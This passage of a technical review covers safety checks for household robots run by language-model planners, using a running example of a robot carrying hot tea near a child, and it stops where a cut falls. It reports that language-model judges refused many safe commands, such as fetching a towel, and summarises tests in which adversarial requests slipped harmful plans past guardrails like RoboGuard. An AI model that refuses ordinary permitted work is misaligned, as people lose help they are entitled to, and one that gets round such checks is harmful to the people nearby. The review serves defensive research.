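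### Agents with decision rules that software can check

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that stores what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is trying to achieve (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Its decision rules choose a plan when the agent has certain beliefs. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher verify such agents by proving that they make the right choice given their beliefs, and treat the accuracy of those beliefs as a separate problem. They use a model checker called AJPF, which runs through every possible execution of the agent's actual program. Researchers have applied it to decisions in autonomous vehicles and vehicle platoons.

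*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses such an agent to supervise a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that connects the parts of a robot. The robot's ordinary navigation software chooses the route, and the agent acts as a check on that software. The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The agent has one plan. When the agent receives the belief `too_close`, it sends a stop signal and then adds the belief `stopped`.

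The model checker proved this property:

G (B too_close ⇒ F B stopped)

B means that the agent believes the statement, so the property is that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe that it has stopped. This is much weaker than the original requirement. "Immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker cannot handle explicit times, but even a short delay matters, since a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The agent also believes it has stopped as soon as it sends the signal, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The proof does not cover the laser scanner or the code that turns its readings into `too_close`.

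Benjumea and colleagues also proved that the small program that passes commands to the wheels sends zero speed whenever the agent has requested a stop, and otherwise passes on the navigation software's command unchanged. They did this by rewriting the program's logic in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The robot itself runs a Python version, so the proof applies to the robot only if the two versions match.

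Benjumea and colleagues then tested the whole system. In simulation, the robot came too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times. In the lab, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. The agent and the navigation software shared a scanner and computing hardware, so a single fault could disable both. The researchers say a final version should use separate hardware.

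### Language models as planners

Language models entered robot planning largely because they can work from requests in everyday words.

SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, gave the robot a fixed list of skills. A language model scored how useful each skill would be for the request, and another learned model scored how likely the skill was to succeed from the current state. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two scores, then repeated the process. For example, if the robot has not found the teapot, "pour the tea" might score 0.8 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, giving a product of 0.08. "Find the teapot" might score 0.6 and 0.9, giving 0.54, so the robot would do that first. Neither score measures harm, so if the child asked for the tea, handing her the hot mug could score well on both.

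Other systems had the model write a short program that calls the robot's functions, as in Code as Policies. *ParallelWorld* (2026) lists several successors and adds a step in which the system compares the possible outcomes of different actions before carrying one out.

LLM+P, from 2023, kept the classical planner. The language model translates a request into a PDDL problem file, the planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. People still write the domain file. The planner's guarantees apply only to the problem file it receives, so if someone asks for tea "but stay away from the little one" and the model leaves out the second part, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem. Kim, Park and colleagues also warn that a model can translate several loose safety rules into rigid formulas that contradict each other, so the planner finds no solution.

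In LLM-Modulo, from 2024, the language model proposes a whole plan and external checkers criticise it. Suppose the model proposes a plan that starts with fetching the tea. A checker steps through the plan and reports that `put-mug` fails because the table is not clear. The model keeps trying until every checker accepts a plan or the system gives up. Any guarantee comes from the checkers, so an accepted plan is valid if they are correct, but the model may never propose a valid plan.

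Findings on whether language models can plan reliably by themselves have changed over time. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the classical planner Fast Downward and concluded that even the best were not robust, and that robots needed a combination of the two approaches. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports a different result for newer models. On 360 freshly created tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none. The models did worse when all the meaningful names in the tasks were obscured, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the strongest planners.

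This removes much of the old objection that language models can't plan, but they still aren't sound planners. A sound planner that fails returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a faulty plan that looks just like a good one. Corrêa used a validation tool to tell the two apart, and a robot would need one too. The tasks also came with complete and correct lists of actions and their effects, which no one has for a living room with a toddler in it.

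### How current robots divide reasoning from movement

Google DeepMind's newest robot models separate planning from motor control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks their progress. A separate vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2, controls the body and hands, and a smaller version of it can run on the robot without a network connection. The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists text as the reasoning model's only output. Developers declare the motor model or a robot's navigation functions as tools for the reasoning model to call.

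This split lets a plan check read a call such as "put the mug on the side table" and block it before the motor model receives it. The text of the call doesn't show how the motor model will move the arm, so the movement still needs a motion filter. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may produce a plausible plan and then act in a way that contradicts it, which a plan check would miss.

A classical planner assumes that an action has had its listed effects, whereas ER 2 watches the video to judge whether a step is finished. Google reports that the model assigns video frames to the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. In a different test, which involved finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it reached 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If tea pours at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late adds nearly 50 millilitres,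 enough to overflow a full mug.

In Google's tests, ER 2 also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But in the model card, Google tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot that carries hot tea around a small child arguably fits that description. Google therefore does not offer ER 2 as a substitute for a separate safety check.

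### Inside the planner, after it, or in the training

Engineers can put a rule such as "keep hot drinks away from the child" into the planner as a constraint, into a separate check, or into the model's training. Many robots will use more than one of these methods, but researchers disagree about which to rely on most.

If the rule is in the planner, the planner can look for another way to do the task. With the child in the hall, it sends the tea through the dining room. If the rule were only in a later check, the planner would propose the hall, the check would reject it, and the planner might propose the hall again. For a sound planner, there is also a proof that no plan it produces breaks the rule in its model. But a bug in the planner, or a wrong fact in its model, can cause it to both fail at the task and break the rule. Language-model planners don't have this kind of constraint, since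 a rule in the prompt only makes violations less likely.

Training can influence behaviour that nobody has managed to write a rule for, and it adds no delay while the robot is running. It also suits vision-language-action models, which may have no written plan to constrain. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) cites SafeVLA as a system that builds safety constraints into such a model's training. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from counting how often trained robots finish test tasks without violations. Kim, Park and colleagues point out that these counts are made after the fact and often don't show when the danger began or how serious it was. They found limited evidence overall for safety methods that work on the model that generates the actions.

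*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for separate checks. Foundation models, such as language models, are large networks trained on broad data. The paper argues that training improves their typical behaviour, but that without a separate check, the robot will carry out a dangerous choice the model makes in an unfamiliar situation. Catastrophic accidents are also rare in training data, so the model learns least about the cases that matter most. A single check is too narrow, because a motion filter can't recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and a language model that can recognise it is too slow to prevent a collision.

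They therefore want every plan and command to pass through safety modules that the planner cannot bypass. One module would screen plans, and another would limit motor commands. The modules should share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, and as little training data as possible, so that engineers can verify and update them separately.

However, separate modules can interfere with each other. Kim, Chen and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan check with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. In their preferred design, the plan check instead enlarges the zone that the motion filter keeps clear around the child, for example to 1.0 metre for a hot object from 0.3 metres for an ordinary one. The robot slows down, goes round her and puts the pan down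 farther away. The plan check rejects the plan only if the motion filter cannot keep that distance.

This is a thought experiment in a position paper, and nobody ran it on a robot. The argument is convincing that training alone, or one check alone, leaves gaps, but it doesn't show how many of those gaps a set of modules would close. Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that their guardrail is not a universal solution. They also recognise that a check is hard to make independent of the planner when it is a foundation model too, because models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes something harmful in 1 plan out of 100 and a check misses 1 harmful plan in 20. If the errors are independent, 1 plan in 2,000 is harmful and gets through. If the check makes the same mistakes as the planner and so misses half of its harmful plans, this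 rises to 1 plan in 200.

Sinha and colleagues call it a misconception that engineers can build a capable robot first and add safety afterwards. They describe guardrails as a final layer that complements a safe design. Much of what a check needs depends on earlier design decisions. A rule about spoiled milk won't help if the robot has no sense of smell and can't detect that the milk has gone off. The tea robot needs a temperature sensor, or some other evidence that a mug is hot, before it can apply a rule about hot mugs. It also needs a memory, for example to recall that someone loosened the lid of a jar earlier and that gripping the jar by the lid is now unsafe.

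Their approach has its own difficulties. Most robot training data shows experts succeeding, and recording failures and dangerous situations might put people at risk. Further safety training may also erode the general abilities that made the model useful. These problems give engineers a reason to keep separate checks, and Kim, Chen and colleagues present their modules as a complement to training, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. It is harder to decide how much a robot's makers may rely on a check when they know the planner behind it is unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues earlier advised that a filter should not replace confidence in the main controller, which supports Sinha's side on this question.

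For the tea robot, some rules are worth applying twice. A ban on releasing a hot mug without a surface under it can be a precondition in the planner, so that few plans break it, and also a rule in the plan check, in case the planner has a bug. Different people should write the two versions, because a mistake in a shared file would affect both. Keeping the robot away from the child is mainly the motion filter's job, since she can move faster than the planner can replan. The planner's penalty for using the hall still helps, because it keeps the robot off a route where the filter would have to stop it repeatedly. A rule against approaching someone in an armchair in an alarming way is much harder to write down, so the engineers may have to rely on training for that.

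## Checking a plan before the robot moves

A plan check predicts what would happen if the robot followed a plan and tests the result against the rules before the robot moves. If the planner is sound and its model of the world is correct, the check mainly guards against bugs, but every plan from a language-model planner needs checking.

### Stepping through a faulty plan

Most plan checks use some form of symbolic execution. The software starts with a list of facts that are true now, updates the list with the specified effects of each action in turn, and tests the rules as it goes. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, SafeGate, that uses three kinds of rule. Invariants must hold in every state, guards must hold just before a particular type of action, and abort conditions, which describe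 dangers, must never become true.

Suppose again that the hot mug is on the kitchen counter, a book lies on the side table and the child is playing in the hall. The tea robot's rules might be:

- Invariant: the hot mug is in the gripper or on a flat surface.
- Guard on `carry-mug`: the child is not on the route.
- Guard on `put-mug`: the side table is clear.
- Guard on `clear-table`: the gripper is empty.
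- Abort condition: the child is within 1 metre of the hot mug.

A language model proposes four steps, and the checker works through them:

| Step | Robot afterwards | Mug afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. drive to the kitchen through the hall | kitchen | counter | passes |
| 2. grasp-mug | kitchen | gripper | passes |
| 3. carry-mug to the living room through the hall | – | – | fails: the child is on the route |
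| 4. put-mug | – | – | not tested |

The checker stops at the first violation and reports the step, the action and the rule it breaks. It does not check step 4, because that step would start from a state the robot should never reach.

The planner changes step 3 to go through the dining room, and the checker starts again. Step 3 now passes, but step 4 fails because the book is on the table. The planner then inserts `clear-table` just before `put-mug`. That fails too, because the robot is holding the mug and has no free gripper. On the third repair, the planner moves `clear-table` to the start, and the plan passes. A classical planner with the same rules in its model would have found this plan on its first attempt.

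SafeGate allows a fixed number of failed repairs and then rejects the task. With a limit of two, it would have rejected the task of bringing the tea, although one more repair would have produced a good plan.

Like the planner, the checker would find nothing wrong with the hall if the cameras had missed the child.

### Four kinds of check

Plan checks differ in what they read, and therefore in what they can miss.

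| Kind | What it reads | What it costs | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | the plan, a model of the actions, the starting state and the goal | often under a millisecond to run, but somebody has to write the model | hazards missing from the model, or a wrong goal |
| Temporal-logic monitor | the sequence of actions or states, and a formula | about a millisecond to run, plus an expert or a language model to produce the formula | errors in the formula, and events the plan doesn't list |
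| Simulation | a model of the robot, the objects and how people may move | computing time for each action and each way people might respond | anything the simulator leaves out |
| Language model as judge | the request, the plan and a description of the scene | from one model call to a few hundred | its own mistakes, which no proof bounds |

### Plan validators

VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, is a standard validator for PDDL plans. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use it to sort plans into three groups. A plan is "unsafe" if an action breaks a precondition or a safety constraint. It is "safe but not goal" if every action can run but the goal does not hold at the end, and otherwise it is valid. In their standard test problems, "unsafe" mostly means that a precondition failed. For example, the robot might try to move a block with another block on top of it,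 which would not hurt anyone.

The same caution applies to *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a planner with a built-in validator of about 250 lines of ordinary code. The validator checks rules such as that the robot must have found an object and have an empty gripper before picking it up. It tracks the state in five fields, which cover where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or on. None of them records heat or people, so this version couldn't express the rule about the hot mug and the child. But on a small computer suitable for a robot, the validator took a median of only 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while the language model took several seconds.

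Bui and colleagues tested the validator on 38 household tasks in AI2-THOR, a home simulator, with four language models. It blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met. For the simplest planner, which writes the whole plan at once, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. Three planners with more structure had smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

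A separate experiment tested SAGE with and without the validator on 305 tasks in VirtualHome, another simulator, using an independent scoring system. The validator removed redundant steps and made more of the smaller models' plans executable. As one would expect from a check on preconditions, it did not change how often the plans achieved the right goal. If the planner wrongly takes "my tea" to mean the cold cup left over from breakfast, every step of fetching that cup can still be valid.

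Validators usually check finished plans, but Xu and colleagues run VAL while a language model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", their SafeInferCom software pauses it and has it write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far. If VAL finds the plan valid, the software stops the model and uses that plan. If the plan is unsafe, the software adds VAL's error report to the model's context and lets the model continue.

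They tried this on 500 planning problems with three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model, all now well behind the best models:

| Method | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Up to three attempts, with feedback after each | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom, one attempt | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom, up to three attempts | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

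The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 500 problems, so there was little reason to use a language model when a complete model of the problem was available. The gains were also small for the weakest language model, which seldom proposed a valid plan. Still, one result is a good reason to check early. On problems about moving lift passengers, the largest language model had already produced a valid plan in 84.4% of its failed runs, then abandoned it.

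SafeInferCom did not increase the largest model's average running time, which stayed at about 130 seconds on a data-centre processor. But the time within which 95% of runs finished rose from 276 to 357 seconds, because some runs needed repeated corrections.

### Temporal-logic monitors

A validator needs a model of every action, but a monitor can work with a sequence of events and a formula. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person states each rule in English and a language model translates it into linear temporal logic. An expert then confirms the formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes a formula about the pie, a salmon and a freezer, so a person needs to decide whether the freezer is an acceptable substitute for the fridge.

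The software turns the confirmed formulas into an automaton and uses it to track the robot's state. Before each action, it checks whether the next state is allowed and whether the robot could still satisfy every rule from there. If either check fails, the software blocks the action, and a language model explains the violation to the planner. Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose something similar again.

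Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 household tasks, each with five rules, and report that the system kept strictly to its constraints. However, they took the locations and states of objects directly from the simulator. The guarantee assumes that the robot always knows whether each statement in a formula is true and can predict exactly how each action will change the state. A real robot may not know, for example, whether the fish is in the freezer or behind it.

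RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model instead of an expert to write its safety formulas. It starts with general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a description of what the robot can do. As the robot maps its surroundings, the model applies each rule to the map and writes formulas that name particular places and objects. The model never receives the user's request, so the request cannot influence the formulas. An automaton then tests the planner's proposal against the formulas. If the proposal satisfies them, the robot uses it unchanged.

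*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes RoboGuard as changing unsafe plans as little as possible. However, when a plan fails the safety check, the algorithm in the original RoboGuard paper replaces the whole plan with the safety specification, so a single unsafe step means the robot loses the safe ones too.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications", so, as they point out, the robot is only as safe as the formulas the language model wrote. They tested RoboGuard with requests written to make a robot cause harm, in simulation and on a small wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner. It cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

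Other researchers have since got worse results with RoboGuard. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found that it let through 4 of 70 harmful requests based on its own benchmark (5.7%), and 9 of 97 longer requests, most of which mixed harmless and harmful parts. Obi and colleagues found that it accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands, and 28 of 30 in a set of simulated scenes.

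These researchers were all promoting rival systems, and Obi and colleagues used RoboGuard to judge commands, although it was built to judge plans. But the tests also differ in which dangers the rules had to cover. Many of the simulated scenes were dangerous because of missing information or because of what might happen after the robot had finished, and RoboGuard's rules did not cover either. The 2.5% figure therefore depends as much on the original test as on the method.

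Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard let through in their tests to a badly written formula. In one case, a request would have left an oven on with its door open. The language model wrote a formula that forbade the robot from ever switching the oven *off*. The automaton enforced this formula correctly and so approved the plan.

### Early ethical checks and the simulation of consequences

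Before language models, a few researchers had built checks with explicitly ethical aims. In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It tested each proposed use of lethal force against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot did not fire by default, and could do so only if no constraint prohibited it and at least one obligation required it.

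*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, describes a robot with a "consequence engine" that simulated its possible next actions, predicted what would happen to the robot and to others nearby, and favoured actions that kept others from harm. The tests used small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people and headed towards a hole. When one stand-in was in danger, the robot could move across and divert it. When two were in danger, it sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it dithered between them until it was too late to save either.

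Each prediction may have been reasonable, but the robot kept reconsidering, and a small change in position could make the other stand-in look like the better one to save. The robot would probably have done better if it had chosen either one and stuck to it. So a check that evaluates one moment at a time can approve every movement in a sequence that achieves nothing.

Simulation can reveal consequences that nobody wrote into a list of effects, such as a mug catching on a lamp's cord, if the simulator models the cord. Household simulators are often much simpler. Xu and colleagues used a checker based on VirtualHome, which represents a home as a graph of objects and their relations. Such a graph can show that the mug ends up on the table, but not that tea spills over the rim. With feedback from this checker during its reasoning, the middle-sized model's success rate rose from 20% to 59%, and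 its output grew from about 1,200 to 4,400 tokens.

A person's movements are harder to simulate than a mug's. A robot moving at half a metre per second takes 20 seconds to carry the tea 10 metres through the dining room. In that time, a child walking at 1 metre per second could cover 20 metres and be almost anywhere in the home. Passing a simulation of only her most likely path is weak evidence that the plan is safe, but almost any plan would fail if the simulation had to cover every path she could take.

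### Language models as judges

Unlike the other checks, a language model can flag a plan that breaks no written rule. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes SAFER, in which a separate safety model adds checks to a plan and a judge scores the plan for safety. The safety model does not share the planner's context, so a misleading conversation with the planner is less likely to affect it, but the two models may still make the same mistakes.

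Models that judge commands can also be far too cautious. Obi and colleagues gave 230 household and navigation commands to two general-purpose models, with instructions to authorise each command, reject it or request more information. Both models stopped all 100 unsafe commands, but GPT-4o authorised only 43 of the 83 safe ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 10. They did not authorise even some ordinary requests, such as bringing a towel from a shelf.

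SafeGate reduces this problem by splitting the decision into stages. A language model first lists possible hazards, looking separately at the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. A second stage matches each hazard to a human-written template whose invariants, guards and abort conditions would prevent it. Ordinary code then makes the final decision. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks for help if the hazard has no template or if critical information is missing. Otherwise, the planner can start work under the templates' rules.

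SafeGate also stopped all 100 unsafe commands and authorised 77 of the 83 safe ones. It did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for clarification. One example is "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when nobody has said what is in the bottle. SafeGate asked about only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o on its own. Obi and colleagues say it could resolve many of the others by reasoning, but they had labelled those commands as ones it should ask about.

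These figures cover only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues did not measure how often SafeGate's symbolic execution catches a bad plan, and they report only qualitative results from their physical robot. SafeGate blocked every task in the 30 simulated scenes, but all of the tasks were hazardous, so this test could not measure how often it refuses safe tasks.

### Hazards that no single step contains

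Suppose the planner outputs "carry the mug to the living room" and leaves the route to the navigation software. A monitor with the rule "never carry a hot mug through the hall" approves the plan because the hall isn't in it. The navigation software then picks the shortest route, which goes through the hall.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker a map and an "action contract", which lists every route the navigation software is permitted to take for each command. GARV searches all of these routes while tracking the rules, and certifies the plan only if no route breaks a rule. If one does, GARV returns it as a counterexample. This matters when two routes are equally short and only one is safe, because the software may take the safe route when the plan is checked and the unsafe one later.

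In 28 hand-built cases, filling in the missing stops exposed all 12 hazards that the researchers had hidden between listed actions, and gave the right verdict on the other 16 cases. They then tested RoboGuard with a language-model planner on 14 cases. RoboGuard approved two plans whose routes went through a forbidden construction area, even though it had written the correct rule. In another five cases, the checker gave no verdict because it and the planner used different formats for an "inspect" command.

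If the navigation software will follow a prescribed route, GARV can also look for a safe one. It found one in 72 of 90 tests on generated maps, and in the other 18 there was none within the permitted length. Deleting the forbidden area from the map and finding the shortest remaining route worked equally well in all 90. GARV is more useful for rules that depend on order, such as "do not enter this area before visiting the checkpoint". The search took around 2 milliseconds on the largest maps, which had 100 regions. All these tests ran on a computer, without a robot driving the routes.

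Harm can also come from combining steps that are acceptable separately. Laying a tea towel on a cold hob is harmless, and so is switching on an empty hob, but doing both could start a fire. Taheri and colleagues' planner, RuleGraph, looks for such combinations. It splits a request into parts and has a language model judge each part in the context of the whole request. When some parts are dangerous together, it drops the fewest parts needed to remove the danger and builds a goal from the rest.

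RuleGraph then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies all the rules. Another language model judges each plan without receiving the planner's explanation of why it is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

On the 97 longer requests, RuleGraph produced no harmful plans and handled 81 requests completely correctly, usually by doing the harmless part and leaving out the rest. RoboGuard handled 16 completely correctly, partly because it was designed to accept or replace whole plans. RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a separate harmless set. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the graph with a single plan that had to satisfy every rule at once, the system produced two harmful plans and handled 65 requests completely correctly. Since 65 is still far more than RoboGuard's 16, much of the benefit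 probably came from splitting up the request.

This method requires many model calls. If eight rules apply, merging in pairs can require 15 separate planning problems (8 + 4 + 2 + 1). Each problem may take up to seven rounds, with one call to write and one to judge, for a total of 210 calls in the worst case. Because language models do the judging, the checks can't prove that the next request will be safe. If the true failure rate were 3%, a run of 97 requests without a failure would still happen about one time in 20.

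### How approved plans still go wrong

A valid plan for the wrong goal is hard to catch automatically, because the software that tests whether the robot achieved the goal may also be wrong. Bui and colleagues found that one automatic goal checker scored reference plans that were known to work at only 8%. They therefore had two people rate 72 results without knowing which planner had produced them. According to these ratings, SAGE achieved 53% of its tasks, so nearly half failed despite the validator. For the tea robot, the simplest protection may be to repeat the goal in plain words before starting: "I'll bring the hot tea from the kitchen counter and put it on your side table."

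Repair loops are easier to notice. Xu and colleagues saw models repeat the same error, such as moving a block before clearing the one on top of it, until they ran out of time, even though the feedback identified the problem. After three identical violations in a row, their software tells the model to rethink its whole strategy. RuleGraph revises the goal when it can't find a plan, and refuses if the revised goal is the same as the old one. A limit on attempts ends the loop, but it doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the planner is bad at repairs. If the tea robot had given up after two repairs, its owner might reasonably have concluded that there was no safe way to bring the tea.

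An approved plan can also become unsafe before the robot finishes it. Clearing the table, driving to the kitchen and grasping the mug might take a minute, long enough for the child to move from the hall to the dining room. Kim, Park and colleagues point out more generally that evidence about a plan does not guarantee safe physical execution once the robot's perception or behaviour drifts from what the plan assumed. An out-of-date map can likewise invalidate GARV's certificates.

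SafeGate partly addresses this by rechecking the guards and abort conditions before every action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. If the child is already in the dining room when the robot is about to leave the kitchen, the guard on `carry-mug` fails and the robot halts. Engineers could also store with each approval the facts it relied on and how long each one stays reliable. A sighting of the child might be reliable for a second or two, while a record that the side table is flat might be reliable for months.

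Even so, `carry-mug` is a single action that lasts 20 seconds. If the child walks into the dining room 5 seconds after it starts, the next scheduled test is 15 seconds away. Splitting the journey into shorter actions would shorten that wait, but only the motion filter can stop the wheels between tests.

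## Checking each motion while people are near

A motion filter repeats its test many times a second, so it can slow the tea robot when the child walks in halfway through a 20-second trip.

### Monitor, switch and backup controller

Engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance. A monitor tests each command, a switch passes or blocks it, and a backup controller replaces any blocked command. Sha's Simplex architecture has this form. On the tea robot, the backup controller could simply brake. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that adjust the command without a separate switch.

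A monitor that waits until the robot breaks a rule may act too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rules now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can go on obeying them. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, since it hasn't hit anything yet, but not in the safe set.

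It is hard to find a safe set large enough for the robot to do its job. Small ones are easy to find. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot surrounded by stationary objects will never hit one if it never moves. If engineers could calculate the largest safe set, they could build what Hsu and colleagues call a "perfect" filter, which overrides a command only when that command would take the robot out of the set. "Perfect" here means only that the filter interferes as little as possible. It might leave the tea robot alone until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as the wheels allow, which most people would dislike.

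### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a rule into a number, *h*, which is positive when the robot has room to spare and zero at the limit. The filter then restricts how fast *h* may fall. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person at distance *d*. Then

*h* = *d* − 0.5

and a common condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*

*h* may fall no faster than its current value per second, so the limit gets stricter as the person gets closer. At the fastest rate allowed, *h* shrinks by about 63% each second but never reaches zero, so the robot never breaks the rule.

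If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to share the permitted closing speed with them:

| Distance | *h* | Fastest permitted closing speed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 1.5 m/s | approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | stand still |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 | 0.7 m/s | retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | retreat at 1.0 m/s or faster |

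At 2 metres, the filter reduces a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second to 0.5, but leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged. When the robot can also move sideways, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the controller's original one, so the robot may veer around the person instead of slowing down.

Now suppose the person is 1.2 metres away and there is a wall behind the robot. To satisfy the condition, the robot would have to retreat at 0.3 metres per second, but the wall blocks it, so the filter can't permit any command. The software still has to send something to the motors. If it stops the wheels, the person will cross the half-metre line 0.7 seconds later. The proof doesn't apply here because it relies on a permitted command always existing.

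A more cautious choice of *h* would help with the wall, but no filter can guarantee that the robot will keep this rule around every person, because someone who keeps walking faster than the robot can reverse will catch it from any starting distance. Engineers have to either assume that people don't behave like that or choose a weaker rule, such as requiring the robot to be stationary by the time anyone reaches it.

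The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real base needs time to brake, so engineers usually include its speed in *h*, for example by subtracting the braking distance. They also choose how strict the condition is. If *h* were allowed to fall at up to 2*h* per second, the robot could still approach at 0.4 metres per second when it is 1.2 metres away. It would finish its errands sooner but have to brake later and harder.

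### A verified stop, always in reserve

The weaker rule is the basis of many reachability filters. A reachable set contains every state that the robot or a person could occupy within a given time, and the filter tests whether the robot's set and the person's could overlap before the robot has stopped. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, build on this idea in SARA shield, a filter for robot arms. In its basic form, which allows no contact with a moving arm, the filter repeats four steps:

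1. It calculates the next small piece of the movement the controller wants.
2. It adds a complete braking movement along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that each part of the arm could occupy during this combined movement, and all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm makes the small movement. If they do, the arm carries out the braking movement that passed the test in the previous cycle.

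Suppose the tea robot used the same method for its base. It is driving at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling 0.1 metres as it does so. If the filter uses 1.6 metres per second as the child's top speed in any direction, she could cover up to 0.64 metres in that time. The next movement therefore passes if she is farther away than 0.74 metres plus an allowance for measurement errors and delays.

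The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and begins each new movement only if it has already verified a way to stop. If the next test fails, it can still use the previous stopping movement. As long as the assumptions hold, this method always has a verified movement available, unlike the barrier filter in the corner. But the proof treats a stationary robot as safe whatever happens next, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a staircase.

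Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the software calculates larger sets that contain them. SARA shield represents each arm segment and body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Capsules make the calculation fast but overestimate the space each part could occupy, so the robot sometimes stops for a collision that couldn't have happened. They also cover the whole interval between cycles. Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that tests only separate moments can miss a violation between them.

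### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a safe sequence of commands instead of relying on one prepared braking movement. At each step, it uses a model of the robot to choose the next *N* commands, *u*₀ to *u*_(N−1), by solving

minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*_des‖²

subject to two requirements. Every predicted state must obey the rules, and the last one must belong to a set already known to be safe, such as the set of states where the robot is at rest and clear of obstacles. The robot carries out only *u*₀, and the filter solves the problem again with new measurements. If the software finds no solution in time, the robot can continue with the rest of the last good sequence.

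This approach can avoid a collision when braking alone would not. If the child sits down just inside the base's stopping distance, the optimisation may find a sequence that steers around her.

The drawback is that the robot must be able to reach a safe state within a short horizon. Suppose the filter looks one second ahead and may brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, to avoid spilling the tea. The robot can stop within the horizon only from speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second, so the filter will hold it to that speed even in an empty room. Looking two seconds ahead would double the speed limit, but the optimisation would take longer and the filter would need to predict the child's movements twice as far ahead. And if the model overestimates how tightly the base can turn, the escape route may take the robot over her foot.

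### Keeping a distance

Factories have used a simpler version of these tests for years. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it, and a formula gives the distance this requires. The formula appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with workers. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, has since incorporated that specification's content. The protective distance is

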